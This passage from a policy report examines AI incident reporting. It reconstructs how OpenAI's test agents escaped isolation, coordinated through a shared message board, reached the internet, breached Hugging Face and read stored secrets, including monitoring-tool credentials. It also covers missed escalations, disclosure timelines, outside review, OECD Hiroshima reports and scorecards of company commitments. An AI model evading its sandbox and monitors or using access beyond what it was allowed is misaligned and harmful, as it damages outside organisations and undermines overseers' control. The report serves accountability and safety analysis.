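The Hiroshima wording on incidents also applies only after a model is released. The best-documented incident of 2026 happened during internal tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for it.

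### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. It had at least three earlier chances to notice that the isolation had failed, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August.

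In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared server as a message board and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled the later events did not know about the message board.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, which were using a server to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue, and the breach of Hugging Face began 14 days later.

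By 5 July, the agents had overloaded the server and it had stopped working. Responders discovered an administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge still did not understand the message board's significance, so OpenAI had repaired the server without addressing the agents' cooperation. The agents had a new message board running by 8 July.

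Escalation failed for the May warning, triage for the June warning and containment for the July warning, so a company that fixed only one of these steps could still miss the next incident.

OpenAI's tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI has since set a rule, described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that responders should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the rule helps only if someone rates the alert as severe, and on 27 June the on-call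 staff had seen the message board and judged that the run could continue.

### Who knew and who decided?

Some OpenAI employees had complained about the monitoring well before July, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times on 29 September (republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*). Two employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

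The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly well established. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from anonymous employees. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The Times disclosed in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The emails concerned monitoring in general, so they don't show that any executive knew about the message board.

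OpenAI left a gap in its detection by not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on the July evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for the retrospective review.

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. If so, an employee who wanted more monitoring had to persuade two people, at least one of whom, Brockman, was also responsible for keeping the company on schedule. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns gave employees a way to complain, but it could not make anyone act on the complaint.

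Outside researchers described similar treatment. Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey called the lengths Hacktron's researchers had gone to "pretty sad", though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, said its report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official reward programme until one of the foundation's analysts contacted friends at the company. OpenAI had promised this kind of programme in the White House and Seoul commitments.

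OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August, and they differ slightly on blame. According to the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI wrote in the shorter post that they "should have". OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in escalation had contributed to the incident.

The technical report describes a new protocol for misbehaving models. It will define which events staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Nobody clearly owned these decisions in May and June. Although the list appears under the heading "Changes made", most of it is in the future tense, and OpenAI was still developing the severity levels. The protocol also provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", a qualifier that also weakens the Hiroshima Code.

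### Notice, publication and correction

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating the alert from 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source of the breach on 21 July.

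An incident on 18 June involved the Australian government's Medicare portal. The developer learned of it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

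| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal team sees the message board, about 26 May | OpenAI begins shutting down the evaluation, 19 July | About 54 days |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring alert, 27 June | OpenAI begins shutting down the evaluation, 19 July | 22 days |
| Hugging Face | Breach begins, 11 July | OpenAI discovers its agents' role, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI discovers its agents' role, 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | Same day |
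| Hugging Face | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | First public account, 21 July | 1 day |
| Hugging Face | First public account, 21 July | Technical report, 26 August | 36 days |
| Medicare portal | Event, 18 June | Developer learns of it, August | 44 to 74 days |
| Medicare portal | Developer learns of it, August | Australian government told, 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| Anthropic | Earliest evaluation involved, April | Public disclosure, 30 July | 91 to 120 days |

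Meta and Google are missing from the table because the press reports give no dates for the events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that Meta, like Anthropic, had disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests. According to the Times, Google had made a similar disclosure by 29 September.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a long time to recognise the problem but reported it quickly once it did. Reporting deadlines, such as those in the EU code, usually run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice a breach and one day to report it would meet the deadline. In the Medicare case, there was also a delay of at least ten days, and possibly forty, after the developer knew of the incident.

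In July, OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August, it had changed its description of the second model to an internal prototype not intended for release. The public first heard about the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's staff had seen it about ten weeks earlier.

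In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists other updates, including the agents' limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are a failure of public reporting only if a company makes them silently, and that dated corrections preserve what it knew at each point. This is a sensible standard, because waiting for a complete account would delay the first warning. In late September, a group of engineers and researchers published further findings about the agents' behaviour, and a retrospective review by OpenAI found other unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected.

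### How far did the outside review reach?

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The researchers had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

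OpenAI limited the review to 26 June through 13 July and excluded the May events, its own investigation and its plans for improvement. The researchers looked mostly at the last week of the review period. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish why the May sighting went no further or how executives handled the staff warnings. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account and the Times report on those questions. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

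OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The researchers stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stood by their conclusions, but wrote that they had been aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. This disclosure is helpful, but it shows a weakness of voluntary review, since reviewers who need a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism.

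A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

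### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

So far, each company has decided for itself whom to tell about an incident and when. A reporting system would settle those questions in advance. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that designers of such a system have to make. It draws lessons from nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

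| Choice | Options | Evidence from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Few systems pursue both, because the goals call for opposite designs |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties; various recipients | The aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers |
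| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Most systems don't handle both safety and rights |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards, situations, near misses or actual harm | In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Legal duties mostly cover severe harm; near-miss reporting is mostly voluntary |
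| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Fear of reprisal is a main reason that individuals don't report |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Crash investigators without regulatory power get more cooperation |

The goal of an incident reporting system affects most other choices about its design. A company will report as little as it can if a regulator can fine it for what it reports. Preventing anyone from using reports against the company may lead it to report more, but leaves victims without redress. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need one system for learning from incidents and another for holding companies accountable.

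The most admired voluntary reporting system is in aviation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975 and has received more than two million reports. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. The system has produced safety information that was unavailable elsewhere.

The US rail regulator copied the aviation model and also had NASA run its programme, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective. The case matters for AI because most companies stayed out despite the same trusted operator and a similar promise of confidentiality. AI developers compete intensely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions of the kind that help run some aviation programmes. Wei and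 Heim are therefore unsure whether the aviation model would suit AI.

Mandatory reporting has some measurable benefits. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. But companies exploit vague wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. If a law exempted incidents in "test environments", AI developers would probably reason similarly.

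The Hugging Face breach would also be hard to classify in many of these systems. Safety measures are meant to stop an AI system from harming outsiders, while security measures protect the system from attack. The breach was mainly a safety incident for OpenAI but a cyberattack for Hugging Face. If the two companies had reported it to different agencies, each agency would have received only part of the information. OpenAI similarly noted that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the traditional categories and can require several specialist teams within the company.

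### Who shares information with whom?

AI developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum can warn competitors quickly without publishing a method of attack. But the information goes to members, and the company that OpenAI's agents attacked was not one of them. Outsiders also can't easily see whether members share their own embarrassing incidents or only the threats they face from others.

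The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, such as what the system did and whom it harmed. If companies and governments used the same criteria, researchers could compare incidents across countries. The framework standardises the content of a report, but each country decides who must file one. Since 2023, the OECD has also run a monitor that collects incidents from news coverage, but such a monitor would have missed the May sighting at OpenAI because no journalist knew about it.

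None of the four layers in the White House Accord requires a company to report incidents to anyone outside it. In October 2026 the US government assigned work on a protocol for AI labs to report breaches. The seven choices are useful for judging such a protocol, and the two that matter most here are whether it covers near misses and whether the recipient can punish the company that reports. A protocol limited to confirmed breaches of outside systems would not have required OpenAI to report anything on 27 June, when a report might still have helped.

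### Should companies report near misses confidentially?

The May sighting looked like a near miss at the time, because the agents had acted outside their limits but OpenAI had no evidence that they had harmed anyone. Near misses are valuable because they are common and happen before any damage is done. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

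People are more likely to report incidents if the reports are confidential. An engineer is more willing to describe a mistake if the report won't get a colleague fired, and a company is more willing if the report won't help a competitor or a plaintiff. These fears are reasonable. By the time OpenAI published its technical report, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. A lawsuit followed. Some details also shouldn't be public because attackers could use them.

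A confidential channel could also have helped other developers in the spring. The evaluations behind Anthropic's disclosures went back to April, and OpenAI's team saw its agents reach the internet in May. If both companies had noticed and shared these problems early, each would have had a reason to check its test environments before July.

The argument for publishing incidents is that outsiders can't otherwise tell a careful company from one that doesn't disclose its failures. Publication also helped in this case. Hugging Face described the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day. Once OpenAI had found the credentials, the two companies could match their evidence. Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted it, since a company that reads about a competitor's failure has a good reason to search its own logs, but the timing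 doesn't prove this.

Removing names from incident reports would probably protect AI developers less than it protects airline pilots. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of pilots could have written it. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a technical description of a model might easily identify its maker to the others. Legal protection for good-faith reports would therefore matter more to these companies than the removal of names.

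Confidentiality is easier to justify for events that stay inside the company. Once a model has entered someone else's system, the owner needs to know immediately, and other possible victims may need a public warning. For internal near misses, companies could report the details confidentially to a body that doesn't regulate them, and that body could publish the number and type of reports from each company. Readers would need to interpret the counts carefully, because a company with good monitoring would report more near misses than one that wasn't looking for them. But a developer that ran thousands of evaluations and reported no near misses would need to explain why.

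## What do the public reports show, and what do they leave out?

In February 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit, the OECD launched a questionnaire that companies can use to report publicly how they apply the Hiroshima Code. The G7 countries had promised in March 2024 to find a way to monitor the code, and they asked the OECD to develop one. The OECD tested the questionnaire that summer. Answering it is voluntary, as is following the code.

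### How the reporting framework works

The first version had 39 questions under seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions. Many of the questions have several parts.

| Theme | Questions | One of the questions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Does the organisation use incident reports to help identify risks? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How does it address vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks? |
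| Transparency reporting | 5 | Does it publish clear reports on what its systems can and cannot do? |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | Does it keep a record of the steps it takes after an incident? |
| Content authentication | 2 | Does it label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What research is it pursuing to reduce social and environmental risks? |
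| Human and global interests | 4 | Does it support digital literacy or training? |

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the rules. A company confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full under the company's name. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they don't assess whether the answers are true. A company that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire appears on a list called the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand. The OECD states that a listing neither endorses the company's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

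The OECD may remove a company from the list if it gave inaccurate information, acted inconsistently with its report or went more than a year without submitting a new one. On paper, this is a stronger penalty than any in the code itself. But the OECD doesn't look for false answers, and a company caught by someone else would lose only its listing. In the earlier worked example, outsiders had to catch more than 90% of false reports to deter a company with so little to lose.

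### Who reported?

The OECD had published 19 reports by early May 2025. It analysed 20 that September, and had 24 by late November and 25 by the end of the year. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, called this a modest result for a project of the world's leading economies. The OECD then received 31 reports under version 2.0 of the questionnaire between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, and four more organisations reported in November.

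The table covers nine frontier developers, all of which signed the Seoul commitments. It combines the OECD list of reports as of 30 November 2026 with page counts from a Brookings study discussed below.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Reported (60 pages) | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported (30 pages) | Reported |
| Google | Reported (28 pages) | Appears to have reported |
| Anthropic | Reported (10 pages) | Reported |
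| Amazon | Reported (23 pages) | No report, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | No report, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul text, only these six have reported. Some of the others may be ineligible, because a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule appears to exclude Chinese developers such as Zhipu. Meta and xAI are American, so they could have reported in either round.

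When version 2.0 launched on 28 May 2026, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form. Six months later, 35 organisations had done so, including some that had never pledged, such as Anthropic. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged but still hadn't completed it, though filling in a form is about the easiest promise a company can keep. More reports may follow, since the OECD has extended the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

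Companies have also followed the yearly reporting rule only loosely. Most first-round companies reported in April 2025, and none filed again before June 2026. The OECD was partly responsible because it did not launch the new form until late May.

The list has grown mostly through companies that don't build frontier models. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine did by September 2026, after France took over the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. One was RATP, which runs the Paris metro. A South Korean preparatory school reported in both rounds. Frontier developers filed five of the 25 reports in the first round and, counting Google, five of the 31 in the second, so readers can learn little from totals for all participants about the companies whose models carry the most severe risks.

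### What the companies describe

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises their findings. Organisations with highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and used more advanced methods to evaluate them. Companies commonly reported several layers of security, including "zero-trust" networks, which treat no user or device as safe by default, and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in.

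Companies that serve consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts, which outsiders can't read. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools, which the larger firms were still piloting.

The OECD also found "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". This finding rests on how the companies described themselves, since the first round had no earlier round to compare it with. In its press release announcing the analysis, the OECD (2025) stated that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, but the reports show only that the developers say they are taking such steps.

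Some of the answers do give outsiders useful facts about how these companies are governed. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft reviewed launches "in certain circumstances". Google wrote that decisions by Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council "inform releases", a phrase that leaves open whether the council can block one. Anthropic reported that it teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders could later hold the companies to these statements.

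### Why the reports are hard to compare

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by Brookings. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework or worked for developers, deployers or civil society groups. They thought the framework valuable, partly because so many governments support it, but found that most answers in the reports "remained high-level and difficult to verify".

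The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and half of them had 17 pages or fewer. Length was a poor indicator of content. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service provider, wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

The reports also differ in scope and perspective. Thirteen companies described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. If one company describes its company-wide testing policy and another describes tests of a single model, a customer can't tell from the two reports which company tests its models more thoroughly.

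About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links, some to add detail and others in place of an answer. The larger firms, which already publish a lot elsewhere, linked the most. Bogen and colleagues noted the paradox that companies under intense public scrutiny, with staff who could easily have answered in detail, sometimes gave less information than small firms. Linking lets a company keep one page up to date instead of several, but if that page changes or disappears, a reader can't establish what the company claimed on the date of its report.

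Most organisations didn't clearly distinguish what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. A statement such as "We assess models for misuse before release" could describe an established team's work or a procedure that hasn't started yet. Companies also rarely gave figures, such as error rates or benchmark results, for the red-teaming and safety evaluations they described, so readers could learn that a test existed but not what it found.

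Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the form for this. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, which invites a "yes" and a general description. Answers on accountability were particularly thin and gave few details about how companies assign responsibility or make sure that someone exercises it.

### Why companies take part

Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies along with four American ones, and described the results in the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The participants were writing for five audiences:

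- **International bodies.** Companies wanted to be visible in discussions of AI governance and to show that they followed international norms.
- **Governments and regulators.** They hoped to gain trust and to influence future rules.
- **Business customers and partners.** A report could clarify who was responsible for which risks under a contract.
- **The public.** Some companies presented themselves as ethical, including to students looking for jobs.
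- **Their own employees.** The report helped departments agree on how the company governed AI.

Four of these audiences are outside the company, and a good impression would satisfy most of them. Salesforce openly stated the commercial motive in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

The best reason to think that the reports change anything is their effect inside the companies that write them. To answer 39 questions, a company has to get its engineers, lawyers and executives to agree on who does what, and many interviewees valued this work as much as the published report. Bogen and colleagues found that the process helped organisations identify gaps and bring scattered policies together. For example, an official who discovers while filling in the form that nobody is responsible for incident reports may well appoint someone.

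This evidence is limited because the interviewees had chosen to take part and had reasons to describe the effort as worthwhile. None of them is known to have delayed a model or changed a threshold because of the questionnaire. The Brookings survey asked submitters whether completing the questionnaire had encouraged changes to their internal policies, but the published findings describe the benefits in general terms and do not include a count of the answers.

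The external benefits may also be smaller than companies hope. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail, even though they work on AI. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report. With so few readers, a company gains little by reporting, which may be one reason Meta and xAI haven't.

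The interviewees were also unsure how much to disclose, and participants at a stakeholder meeting in Tokyo objected strongly to a proposal to score the reports.

### Three developers on incidents

In April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the same questions about incidents. All three later disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, so their answers are a useful sample. The table covers four questions and sorts the main claims into four kinds: a practice in place, a plan, a link to another answer or document, and a measured result. A claim counts as a practice if the company presents it as something it does or has done, which doesn't prove that the practice exists.

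The answers come from OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you address incidents and emerging risks? | **Practice:** a risk register with an owner for each risk; automated and human detection of misuse. **Link:** two other answers | **Link:** its Transparency Hub | **Practice:** assessments after launch; automated red-teaming. **Link:** its safety framework and a research paper |
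| Do you document the steps you take after incidents? | **Practice:** investigation logs; reviews of root causes; lessons shared with relevant teams; records kept for audits | **Link:** its Transparency Hub | **Practice:** incident and crisis response; central records of where models and data came from |
| How do you share information about incidents and risks? | **Practice:** contact with customers; coordinated disclosure of flaws; occasional public posts | **Link:** its Transparency Hub | **Practice:** an agreement with other Frontier Model Forum members; a submission to a transparency index |
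| Do you report on incidents to others and to the public? | **Practice:** contact with customers and regulators; public posts about incidents with "broader impact" | **Practice:** the Frontier Model Forum agreement. **Link:** its Transparency Hub | **Practice:** public posts about incidents. **Link:** one example and a page on cloud outages |

None of these twelve answers contains a measured result. A company could have reported how many incidents it logged in a year, how long staff took to contain them, or how many of the fixes it had completed. One such figure is the 22 days between OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 and the shutdown of its evaluation, but the public learned of that delay only because the agents had broken into another company.

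None of the answers contains a plan. Everything they describe may already have been in place, or the companies may only have worded their answers as things they did or had done. OpenAI did label a plan elsewhere in its report, where it described an international standard for managing AI as "currently under review for future alignment".

OpenAI's 2025 account was the fullest, so readers can compare it with what happened a year later. OpenAI wrote that it shared lessons from incidents with relevant internal teams. Yet the leaders who handled the Hugging Face breach did not know about the message board that one of OpenAI's teams had seen in late May 2026. The 2025 answer could still be true, because it covered only "significant reported incidents", and almost no event could contradict a claim with that qualifier. The team may never have reported the sighting, or nobody may have considered it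 significant.

OpenAI also wrote that it evaluated advanced agents in real time through "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". In July 2026, it was not running the monitors that check models' written reasoning on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could reply that the sentence was about products, since it follows a remark about deployed models. But someone reading the report in 2025 would probably have assumed that the sentence also covered agents being tested.

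In 2025, OpenAI answered "Yes. When appropriate" when asked whether it shared and published information about incidents. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was still developing a framework for reporting misalignment incidents. OpenAI's "yes" therefore referred to case-by-case decisions, made without a published rule on when reporting was appropriate.

Anthropic's report can't be compared with events in this way because it contains so little. In 33 of its 39 answers, Anthropic did little more than direct the reader to other pages, mostly on its Transparency Hub. A copy of the hub describes private bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find flaws, and gives an email address for reporting safety problems. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the page most of the answers link to, also lists pre-deployment tests and an outside certification of its system for managing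 AI. So a link in the table is not evidence that Anthropic lacked a practice. But a reader who wants to know what Anthropic claimed in April 2025 needs the hub as it was then, which the report doesn't preserve.

Google's answers fall between those of the other two companies. Google wrote "yes" when asked whether it documents what it does after incidents, and then mostly described assessments after launch and its "mature" crisis response. Its most useful answer was a link to a public post about an incident, which shows what Google discloses when something goes wrong. None of the three companies described an internal near miss.

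Anthropic's links gave critics almost nothing to quote, unlike OpenAI's detailed answers. A company that expects scrutiny therefore has a reason to write less, as long as readers don't penalise vague reports.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD revised the questionnaire after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a written description. Model developers, application developers and deployers concentrate on the questions that fit their role, and the form is simpler for small and medium-sized firms. New questions cover AI agents. Companies can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

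The tick-boxes have produced some early results on agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Russo and Choi, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they handle agents in their wider risk management. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This last figure is worrying because OpenAI's agents got as far as they did in the Hugging Face breach through a shared server and faulty isolation, which an assessment of the model alone would probably have missed.

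Such a count would have been hard to get from the first version of the form, because when a company didn't mention agents in an open answer, a reader couldn't tell whether it had no controls or had written about something else. A missing answer is more informative when all organisations are asked directly, but the other 18 may still assess whole systems without reporting it.

A ticked box is also easier to contradict than a paragraph full of qualifiers. If a company ticks the box for agent-specific controls and an employee later shows that it had none, the company can't easily claim that readers misunderstood. But ticking a box takes less effort than writing a paragraph, and the same tick could mean a yearly meeting or constant monitoring. A frontier developer and a small consultancy also count equally toward the total of 20.

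Version 2.0 therefore addresses the complaints about comparison fairly well and probably helps small firms, but it does much less about the other criticisms. Tick-boxes alone don't separate current practices from plans, and the main changes the OECD announced don't include a requirement to publish results. The OECD still doesn't verify what companies submit. Bogen and colleagues had also asked that companies say which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked.

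Their most practical suggestion was for reports to answer narrower questions about whether safety teams are independent of product teams, who decides in high-risk situations, how staff escalate a problem and what the board oversees. In early 2026, OpenAI had no settled rule on who could pause an evaluation that was going wrong, and an honest answer about escalation would have had to say so. Companies can provide this information without waiting for a third version of the form. They can already use the free-text boxes to report how many incidents they logged last year and how long they took to contain them.

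## How have companies scored against their promises?

The OECD publishes the Hiroshima reports without grading them, but other organisations have scored AI developers against their promises. The easiest promise to score is the one developers made in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025.

### Which Seoul signatories published a framework?

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents.

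| What they published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something else (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

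METR had already counted twelve in March 2025, so the total didn't rise over the next nine months. Two of the missing companies, Mistral AI and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still published nothing by 3 June 2026, the evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhang and colleagues also wrote in June 2026 that eight signatories had failed to publish, but they took the figure from METR's December list. The evidence for 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute therefore dates from December 2025.

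Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries and none of the three from China. Chinese developers in general publish little about severe risks. A Concordia AI survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Mistral signed the EU code, so it may have a framework that the AI Office can read but the public can't. Even then, it would not have kept its Seoul promise to publish one.

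The number of companies with published frameworks has also become a weaker test of voluntary promises, because a large developer that publishes one now may be doing so only to comply with California's law.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text, then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. They blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

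The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before evidence collection ended, came last with 13%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better from the start. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway and are poor evidence of substantive commitment.

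Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the individual company scores average 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero, and even the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, earned only two of the three points. Some of the zeros are excusable, since a few signatories mostly don't develop models and describing security in detail may help a thief. But each of the three points was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more than they did.

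The best average, 92% for watermarking and tracing content, is misleadingly high. Fourteen companies got full marks, many because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

Some points were much easier to earn than others. All 16 companies got one for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let the institute test their models. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of their products.

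### The safety frameworks

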